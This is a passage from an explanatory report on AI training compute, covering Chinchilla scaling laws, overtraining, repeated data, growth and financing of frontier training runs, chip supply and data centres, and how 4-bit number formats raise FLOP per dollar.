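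Another of Hoffmann's methods is still widely used. Researchers train models of several sizes with the same compute, fit a parabola to the plot of loss against size, and take its lowest point as the best size. The true curve is not a parabola, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculated that for Llama 3.1 405B the resulting error in model size wasted the equivalent of 6.5 per cent of the training compute. That is small compared with the saving from the move to Chinchilla proportions, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) put at a factor of 3.7 by 2023.

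### What a FLOP total predicts

With the best split between parameters and tokens, the part of the loss above E shrinks in proportion to C⁻⁰·¹⁷⁸. The constants depend on the method and the text, so for a given method and text, compute determines the lowest loss a developer can reach. The table uses the refitted constants and 20 tokens per parameter.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Drop from the row above |
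|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 9 billion | 0.18 trillion | 2.141 | |
| 10²³ | 29 billion | 0.58 trillion | 2.032 | 0.109 |
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.960 | 0.072 |
| 10²⁵ | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.912 | 0.048 |
| 10²⁶ | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 1.880 | 0.032 |
| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 1.859 | 0.021 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining avoidable loss, so each step lowers the loss by less than the one before and takes ten times as much compute. Halving the avoidable loss takes about 50 times the compute. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP raises the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct token from 14.8 to 15.3 per cent. This gain is small, but Kaplan and colleagues suggested that even small reductions in loss close to the floor could greatly improve what a model can do.

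A developer doesn't have to hit the best ratio exactly. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a model with half or twice the best number of parameters has a predicted loss at most 0.005 higher. The FLOP total is therefore useful for comparing models whose developers chose somewhat different ratios.

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how well a model performs. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. Chinchilla, with about an eighth of the parameters, beat it on most of the tasks both were tested on. Token count can be just as poor a guide. The model in the European Commission's example has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. Its size term alone is 0.43, so by the same constants no amount of text could bring its loss below 2.24, far above Chinchilla's 1.97.

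Developers also plan training runs around compute. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a company often knows in advance how many chips it will have and for how long. Those two numbers determine most of the cost of the run and, with an estimate of utilisation, its FLOP total. The company can then choose N and D to fit.

### Training past the optimum

Chinchilla proportions give the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but developers also have to pay to run the finished model. Processing a token takes about 2N FLOP, so a smaller model costs less to run. Developers therefore often train a smaller model on far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio, a practice researchers call overtraining.

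According to the formula, the best model for 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute has 91 billion parameters. A model with half as many could reach the same loss if it were trained on 4.8 trillion tokens instead of 1.8 trillion, which would take about 31 per cent more compute. It would then use 9.1 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP for every token it processed, so after about 3.4 trillion tokens it would have made up for the extra training compute. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) made a fuller calculation in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* and concluded that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends the argument to systems that generate several answers to each question, where every extra answer adds to the compute a large model uses.

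| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Gemma 7B | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 857 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion active | 15.5 trillion | 484 |

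In models with downloadable weights, the ratio of training data to active parameters has grown about 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say leading models now have up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, partly because reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate a lot of text.

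Heavy overtraining weakens the link between compute and loss. At 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would train a 9-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 2.01, which a run at the Chinchilla ratio would reach with about a sixth of the compute. The true gap may be wider, because Sardana and colleagues found that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios overestimate how much the extra tokens help, although models kept improving at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

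### When fresh text runs short

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every training token is new. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs 58 trillion tokens, and an overtrained model needs more. The supply of web text is growing much more slowly than compute, as *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) notes, so developers increasingly train on the same text for several full passes, called epochs.

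*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated text with fresh text in models of 23 to 361 million parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four to five epochs in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300, so text can usefully be repeated more times in overtrained models.

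With a fixed supply of text, extra compute eventually stops helping. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted curve predicts the lowest loss for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs, which takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Beyond that, adding parameters or epochs raises the predicted loss, because the model increasingly fits the details of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text.

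In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues add a penalty for this overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of epochs after the first and U is the number of unique tokens. They tested a more detailed version with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Chinchilla formula, which counts repeated text as new, gave 700 million parameters and ten epochs as the best choice, and the resulting model had a loss of 3.02. Their own formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, and that model had a loss of 2.88.

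That run used nearly eight times the compute at which Chai and Xiong's curve turns upwards for the same amount of text, yet its loss was lower than that of Lovelace's best run with half as much compute. Differences in training method probably explain the conflict. Lovelace and colleagues reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent with stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* combined similar measures with larger models and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. An estimate made at 200 million tokens is that, with unlimited compute, this combination would need 5.17 times less text than the baseline.

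These experiments used small models, and nobody has published comparable tests near 10²⁶ FLOP. They do show that once text runs short, the best achievable loss depends on the amount of unique text as well as on total FLOP.

### From loss to useful ability

Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next token, but users care about whether it can write a program or answer a medical question. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide abrupt changes in ability. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed published attempts to predict task scores from loss and found a close fit to a simple linear trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Scores on some tasks stop improving as models grow, and a few get worse. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes the poor predictions partly to the use of average loss, which combines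 many kinds of token and can hide changes in the few that matter for a particular task.

The link between loss and ability is stronger among models trained on the same text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that such models have similar abilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size, network design or tokenizer. A developer can therefore forecast the next model in a series from the earlier ones. Models from companies that use different training text may have equal loss but different abilities.

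## How much has training compute grown, and what paid for it?

Training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 3,000 times as much compute as training GPT-3 did six years earlier. Most of the increase came from spending more money on each run, and the rest came from chips that perform more FLOP per dollar.

### The largest runs since GPT-3

Each model in the table had the highest known training compute of any language model when it came out. The totals for GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG come from applying 6ND to their published parameter and token counts. The estimates and grades for GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok-3 come from a list that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025. Epoch AI later estimated Grok 4's training compute, and Our World in Data published the Astra figure from the same database in December 2026.

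| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.2 × 10²³ | Published parameters and tokens | High |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | Published parameters and tokens | High |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Estimated hardware and running time | Low precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Hardware details and test scores | Low precision |
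| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Running time, available hardware, xAI's statements | High precision |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI estimate | Approximate |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI estimate | Approximate |

The estimate of Astra's training compute is plausible given its reported hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the more than 100,000 GPUs were Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. One common version, the GB200, has about 2.5 times the rated speed of an H100. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform the estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about three and a half months.

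The estimate may also be too low. *GPT 6*, a commentator's page about the model, says pretraining ran from about January to July 2026. Six months at the same utilisation would come to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or less if many of the chips were added late or sat idle.

### Is the growth still fivefold a year?

Epoch AI reports that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of four- to sixfold, for models that were among the five largest when they came out. Our World in Data reports growth of 4.3-fold a year since 2010 for the broader group of models that Epoch AI considers notable.

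The table fits the fivefold trend until early 2025. Compute rose about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and fivefold a year from GPT-4 to Grok-3, but only 1.6-fold a year from Grok-3 to Astra. At the trend rate, the record would have grown 6.5-fold in the fourteen months between Grok 4 and Astra, to 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but it slightly less than doubled.

About half of the notable models have no compute figure, so a larger run may have gone unrecorded. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that there is little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The fivefold trend is therefore based mainly on older models.

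An estimate of training compute inferred from test scores will be too low if the model scores poorly for its compute. This may be true of GPT-4.5, which the mid-2025 list puts at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP based on its test scores. The same list groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as a "next-generation" model when it discusses the likely compute of Claude Opus 4, and Transformer reports that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing.

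The slowdown could also be real. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into post-training. By Transformer's estimate, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern of earlier GPT releases, and OpenAI came close to that amount only a year later, with Astra. Epoch AI had correctly expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6.

A shortage of large data centres can't fully explain a slowdown. The largest known data centre in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months. Much of that capacity may have come online too late to train the models released in September, and SpaceXAI also rents some of it out. Training compute grew roughly fivefold a year from 2020 to early 2025, but the known models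 since then don't show that this rate has continued.

### More dollars and more FLOP per dollar

The compute of a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys, so the growth rates of the two also multiply. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip price-performance grows 1.49-fold. Together they give 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured trend. On a logarithmic scale, where the two factors add instead of multiplying, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth.

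However, the compute trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance figure in 2023. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With an older estimate of price-performance growth, 1.35-fold a year, the product would be 4.7, which is still within the range for compute.

An earlier Epoch AI study found that costs grew more slowly, by 2.4-fold a year. It covered 45 models from 2016 onward that were among the ten largest by compute when they came out, and it counted energy and a share of the hardware's purchase price. Combined with a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in price-performance, this gives only about 3.2-fold yearly growth in compute. Spending still accounts for about three quarters of that growth, so its share depends less on the period chosen than the growth rate does.

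Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour in 2024 for the equivalent of one H100. At that price, the 30.84 million H100-hours used to train Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $60 million. Astra's estimated compute would take 660 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation and cost about $1.3 billion. Both costs are rough estimates, since Meta owned its chips and nobody outside OpenAI knows what it paid per hour.

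### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Astra's estimated training compute is 25 times that of Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI trained Astra on about six times as many chips as Meta used for Llama, and each chip was about two and a half times as fast, which together make a factor of 15. The remaining factor of 1.6 must come from a longer run and any difference in utilisation. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for more than half of the increase.

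Training runs have also become longer. Using 38 frontier models with known or estimated training times, Epoch AI found that run length had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of 1.3 to 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, that accounts for about a fifth of the fivefold yearly growth in compute. Epoch AI itself attributes about a third of the growth to longer runs, but over the period since 2018. If runs had stayed the same length since 2020, compute would have grown about 3.6-fold a year.

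The physical causes do not correspond exactly to the financial ones. A faster chip usually costs more, so only part of its extra speed counts as better price-performance.

### Who pays

A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about as much power as a million American homes, costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Running it costs another $0.9 billion a year. Servers make up about 60 per cent of the total cost of owning such a site.

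OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud companies, which pay the construction costs and recover them through the rent. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

The rental bills have risen quickly. The table combines press reports for 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's plan for 2026, and figures for Anthropic from Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). The sources may not all define compute spending the same way.

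| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | $0.4 billion |
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2026 | About $50 billion planned | Nearly $10 billion in the third quarter |

Investors paid for much of the earlier growth. Anthropic's reported compute bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, while its revenue was $4.5 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, customers were paying enough to cover the compute. Revenue that quarter was $17 billion, twelve times that of a year earlier, according to the company's stock-market filing (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). Compute and infrastructure took 58 per cent of that revenue, up from 48 per cent in the second quarter (TMTPost, 2026, *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*). About half of the bill was for short-term capacity, which cost Anthropic considerably more than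 similar capacity under multi-year contracts.

Anthropic still reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter. Rubio-Licht attributes the loss largely to computing costs, but those costs were well below revenue, so most of the loss must have come from something else.

Revenue is growing about as fast as spending. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Companies with that much revenue can outbid others for chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Only a year earlier, xAI had trained Grok 4, then the largest known model.

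### Final runs, experiments and users

The final training run uses only a small part of a leading company's compute. At 40 per cent utilisation, all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could together have performed Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 16 days. The run's cost, roughly $1.3 billion, is less than 3 per cent of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

Most of the rest goes to experiments and serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and development and about half to serve users. Research and development had a larger share in 2024, and most of that went to experiments, not final runs. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training in 2025.

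Given these proportions, a company can make its largest run several times larger without buying any chips, by postponing experiments or serving fewer users. The largest run can therefore grow faster or slower than the company's total compute for a few years. But serving users competes with training for chips, and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

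The next table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five leading developers used for all purposes at the end of 2025. The unit is the H100 equivalent, which counts each chip by its rated 8-bit speed relative to an H100. The last column assumes a world total of 16 million H100 equivalents in operation.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90 per cent range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
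| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five developers used about 38 per cent of the world's operating AI compute. This estimate assumes that chips go into use three months after they are sold, so that 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold by then were running. If the delay were six months, only about 12 million would have been running, and the five developers' share would be about half. The remaining compute served smaller developers, users of open-weight models, and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose advertisements and posts.

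The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported of the five. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales mix to convert the power into chips and got 1.74 million H100 equivalents. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud bill, gave 1.64 million. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only about 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference, but OpenAI also had an interest in how the comparison looked to its investors.

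### Will there be enough chips?

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that installed capacity has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Both rates are below fivefold a year, so training runs whose compute grows that fast must eventually use a larger share of the world's chips or run for longer.

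A single training run could still use much more compute. Astra's 100,000 GPUs have about as much computing power as 250,000 H100s, which is just over 1 per cent of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. If those GPUs are as fast as Astra's and work together for three and a half months, they could perform about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Supply is a tighter limit on a company's total computing power. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production.

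Chip makers can sometimes expand faster than the trend. Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The chips shipped in the third quarter have more computing power than OpenAI's entire fleet had at the end of 2025. But this is only one quarter from one supplier, and part of the increase came from a switch to more powerful chips, which cannot happen every quarter.

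### Building sites and powering them

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a company that decides in late 2026 to build a much larger site will probably not have it before late 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion, which is already under way, to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, about two and a half times the present capacity of Colossus 2. A nine-month training run on all of Hyperion at 40 per cent utilisation would use about 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the training compute record grew fivefold a year from Astra, it would reach that level around the end of 2028.

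Developers can avoid waiting for slow construction by renting existing sites, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, or by splitting a training run across several sites. Splitting a run also reduces the power needed at each site, although the total stays about the same.

Power needs grow more slowly than compute because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in each of 2024 and 2025 while its compute quadrupled, so its compute per watt rose by about a third a year. At that rate, if training compute grows fivefold each year and runs keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, the largest run's power draw must grow about 2.7-fold a year. If runs stop getting longer, it must grow 3.8-fold a year.

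OpenAI internally forecasts capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts at the end of that year as an example, which would mean growth of 2.5-fold a year from 2025, slower than before but still very fast. At $38 billion per gigawatt, building 12 gigawatts of data centres would cost about $460 billion.

### Why very long runs may not pay

A simple model shows how long a run can usefully be, given that teams starting later have better chips and methods. Suppose a team must finish by a fixed date and can begin T years before it, and that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. The effective compute of the run is then proportional to

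**T × e⁻ᵍᵀ**

The first factor is the running time, T, and the second accounts for what the team loses by starting early. Their product is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year and that hardware price-performance rises 1.35-fold a year. Multiplied together, these gains come to 4.05-fold a year, so g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, about 1.40. The best running time is therefore 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate.

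In the model, a 4.3-month run achieves 82 per cent of the effective compute of a run twice as long, because it starts later with better chips and methods. With the same number of chips, it uses half the chip time. This gives developers a reason to stop well before nine months.

Epoch AI's range for the limit on run length is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because nobody knows exactly how fast methods improve. If its trend continues, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90 per cent range from August 2025 to September 2029. The calculation assumes that progress is smooth and that a team can't adopt better methods mid-run. Epoch AI thinks teams could relax some of the hardware limits by adding newly bought chips partway through, with enough engineering work.

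If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could avoid the slowdown by using more chips at once. Renting 40 per cent more chips for the same time would cost about as much as renting the original number for 40 per cent longer, because both use the same number of chip-hours. However, developers would need to have all the chips available together and keep them busy, which is difficult.

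### Can spending keep rising?

Because spending accounts for most of the growth, a limit on money would matter more than a limit on the length of training runs. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion of it due before the end of 2030. If its compute bill of about $40 billion a year kept growing fourfold annually, it would spend $448 billion in about two years, so its spending will have to grow more slowly unless it signs many more contracts for compute. Its existing commitments are already large for a company that says its revenue comes largely from customers without long-term contracts.

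Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of five cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use savings to keep expanding. In August, however, Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI examined Anthropic's plans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

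Total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, this spending would have to more than double every year for their compute to grow fourfold annually, even with better chips. Three doublings would bring it to about $8 trillion a year, which could happen only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. On its trends page, Epoch AI is more optimistic and expects current trends to continue through 2030.

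If the budget for the largest run stayed constant, training compute would still grow as long as price-performance kept improving. At the current rate of 1.49-fold a year, a fivefold increase would take about four years instead of one.

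## How do newer chips give more FLOP per dollar?

Newer chips give more FLOP per dollar because their speed has risen faster than their price. Adjusted for inflation, Nvidia's 2025 GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its 2016 P100 did. Epoch AI puts the GB300's performance at roughly 200 times the P100's, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Nvidia achieved this gain mainly by fitting more multipliers into each chip. In its newest chips, more of the gain comes from calculating with shorter, less precise numbers.

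### More multipliers per chip

An ordinary processor core spends much of its time and energy fetching numbers and storing results. AI chips reduce this overhead with units built for multiplying matrices, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. To multiply two 16-by-16 matrices, such a unit needs 512 numbers and performs 4,096 multiplications, each followed by an addition. It fetches each number once and uses it in 16 multiplications.

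The rated speed follows from the number of multipliers and the clock rate. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, give these figures for Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation. Each chip has 224 processor blocks, and each block can do 32,768 4-bit multiply-adds per clock cycle, at 2.38 billion cycles a second. Counting each multiply-add as two operations gives:

**224 × 32,768 × 2 × 2.38 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s**

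The GB200, from the earlier Blackwell generation, has 160 blocks, each with half as many 4-bit multipliers as a Rubin block. It runs at 1.90 billion cycles a second, which gives 1.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast because it has 1.4 times as many blocks, twice as many multipliers per block and a 25 per cent faster clock.

All these multipliers need transistors. The H100 has 80 billion, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page, and Rubin has 336 billion. Manufacturers have made transistors smaller, and Nvidia has made the package larger. Blackwell and Rubin packages join two pieces of silicon, each about as big as a chip-printing machine can expose at once.

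Rubin has 4.2 times as many transistors as the H100 and four times the 16-bit speed, so its 16-bit speed per transistor has not improved. Its 8-bit speed is almost nine times the H100's. Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's Tensor Cores only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia did this because it expects most training to move to these formats.

### Memory and links between chips

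Multipliers sit idle unless data reaches them fast enough. Each second, an H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes from its memory and perform 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP. To keep its multipliers busy, it must do about 295 FLOP for every byte it reads.

Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ FLOP. The chip has to read two matrices and write one, which is 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes at 16 bits, so it performs n/3 FLOP per byte. On an H100, the matrices must therefore be about 900 wide before the speed of the multipliers, rather than the memory, limits the calculation. Matrices in large models are usually many thousands wide. Adding two long lists of numbers takes only one FLOP for every six bytes, so an H100 would reach less than a thousandth of its rated speed.

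Faster multipliers need faster memory to supply them with data. Rubin's 8-bit speed is 8.8 times the H100's, but its memory bandwidth is only 5.7 times as high, so it has to do about 50 per cent more 8-bit operations on each byte it reads to keep its multipliers fully used. Nvidia first advertised 13 terabytes a second for Rubin and later aimed for 22. Chu and colleagues expected the first chips to reach about 20, because memory makers were struggling to meet the target. Nvidia now lists 19.2.

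A large model does not fit on one chip, so chips also have to exchange results. Nvidia's direct link between GPUs, called NVLink, carries 0.9 terabytes a second per H100 and 3 per Rubin GPU. Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72 GPUs joined this way. The network between racks carries only 0.45 terabytes a second per GPU, so developers try to keep the heaviest exchanges inside one rack.

### What 16, 8 and 4 bits can store

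A floating point number has one bit for its sign, some for its exponent and some for its fraction. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more fraction bits give smaller steps between neighbouring values. The table shows three common formats and how each stores π, which is about 3.14159.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | π becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (BF16) | 8 | 7 | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.140625 |
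| 8-bit (FP8, E4M3 version) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 3.25 |
| 4-bit (FP4) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The 4-bit format can represent only zero, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

Halving the number of bits in each number lets the same wires and storage deliver twice as many numbers per clock cycle. A multiplier for shorter numbers is also much smaller, so designers can fit at least twice as many multipliers into the same area. The rated speed therefore usually doubles, but designers can choose a different ratio. The GB300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, and Blackwell chips handle 6-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones.

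### How training copes with so little precision

Most values in a neural network would round to zero or overflow if stored directly in 4 bits. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a format that avoids this by giving each block of 16 numbers a shared scaling factor.

Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.03. The computer picks a scaling factor of 0.005, so that 0.03 becomes 6, the top of the 4-bit range. Another number in the block, 0.014, becomes 2.8, which rounds to 3 and stands for 0.015. The scaling factor takes 8 bits, so each number really costs 4.5 bits of memory. (A further factor, shared by the whole matrix, keeps the block factors within their own range.)

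An older 4-bit format, MXFP4, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scaling factors. For the same block, the smallest power of two above 0.005 is about 0.0078. The largest number then becomes 3.84 and rounds to 4, so the value 6 goes unused and the steps between values are coarser.

Developers also keep part of the work in longer formats, a practice called mixed precision. Nvidia's method uses 4-bit numbers for the large matrix multiplications in most layers, and the chip adds up the products at higher precision. Attention and the final layer that produces the probabilities stay at 16 or 32 bits. The main copy of the parameters does too, because a single training step may change a parameter by a tiny fraction of its value, and rounding to one of only eight magnitudes would erase nearly all such changes.

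Rounding can also push many values in the same direction. To prevent this in the backward pass, Nvidia's method rounds the error signals at random. It rounds a value of 2.8 to 3 four times out of five and to 2 otherwise, so the average is still 2.8. Before calculating the parameter updates, the method also mixes the values within each group of 16, which spreads out any very large value that would otherwise force the rest towards zero.

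### Experiments with 4-bit pretraining

Nvidia tested the method on a 12-billion-parameter model that combines attention with Mamba layers, an alternative to attention that takes less compute. It trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, and compared it with the same model trained mostly in 8-bit numbers. About 16 per cent of the layers that could have used 4-bit numbers stayed at 16 bits.

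The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1 per cent higher for the first 8 trillion tokens. The gap then widened to slightly over 1.5 per cent as the learning rate fell. Test scores were mostly close:

| Test | 8-bit model | 4-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| Mathematics average | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Programming average | 59.52 | 56.67 |

Nvidia suspects the difference in programming scores is noise, since one of the two dropped at the last checkpoint. Training broke down when every linear layer used 4-bit numbers, and leaving out any one of the main techniques raised the loss.

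Closing a small gap in loss can take many extra tokens. In a second experiment, Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in each 4-bit format. The loss was about 1.5 per cent higher than in a 16-bit run with Nvidia's format, and 2.5 per cent higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36 per cent more tokens to match the model in Nvidia's format. If extra tokens kept helping at that rate, the model in Nvidia's format would need about 60 per cent more tokens to match the 16-bit run, which would cancel much of the benefit of faster arithmetic.

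Nvidia found that switching to 16-bit numbers near the end of training reduces the gap. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes training a looped model with 4 billion parameters this way, on about 4.5 trillion tokens in Nvidia's 4-bit format and then in 16-bit while the learning rate fell. The schedule ran to 6 trillion tokens. The developers did not exempt the first or last layers of the main network from 4-bit arithmetic, whereas Nvidia had.

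Training Dory in 4 bits was only about 20 per cent faster than in 16 bits, although Blackwell chips are rated at least four times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. The speedup would be the same if work taking up 22 per cent of the original running time had become four times as fast and the rest had not changed. Small models spend relatively more time on work outside the large matrix multiplications, so a larger model might gain more. For now, 4-bit pretraining works at moderate scale, but its rated speed is a poor guide to how much time it saves.

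### Rated speeds by generation

The table gives each GPU's dense speed, which is its speed on ordinary matrices, in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The Blackwell speeds combine Chu's figures with the ratios between formats in Nvidia's 4-bit paper. Prices are in 2025 dollars and cover the chip or module but not the server. Epoch AI gives the H100's price directly, and the other prices follow from Epoch's performance-per-dollar figures. Epoch's price series ends in 2025, before Rubin.

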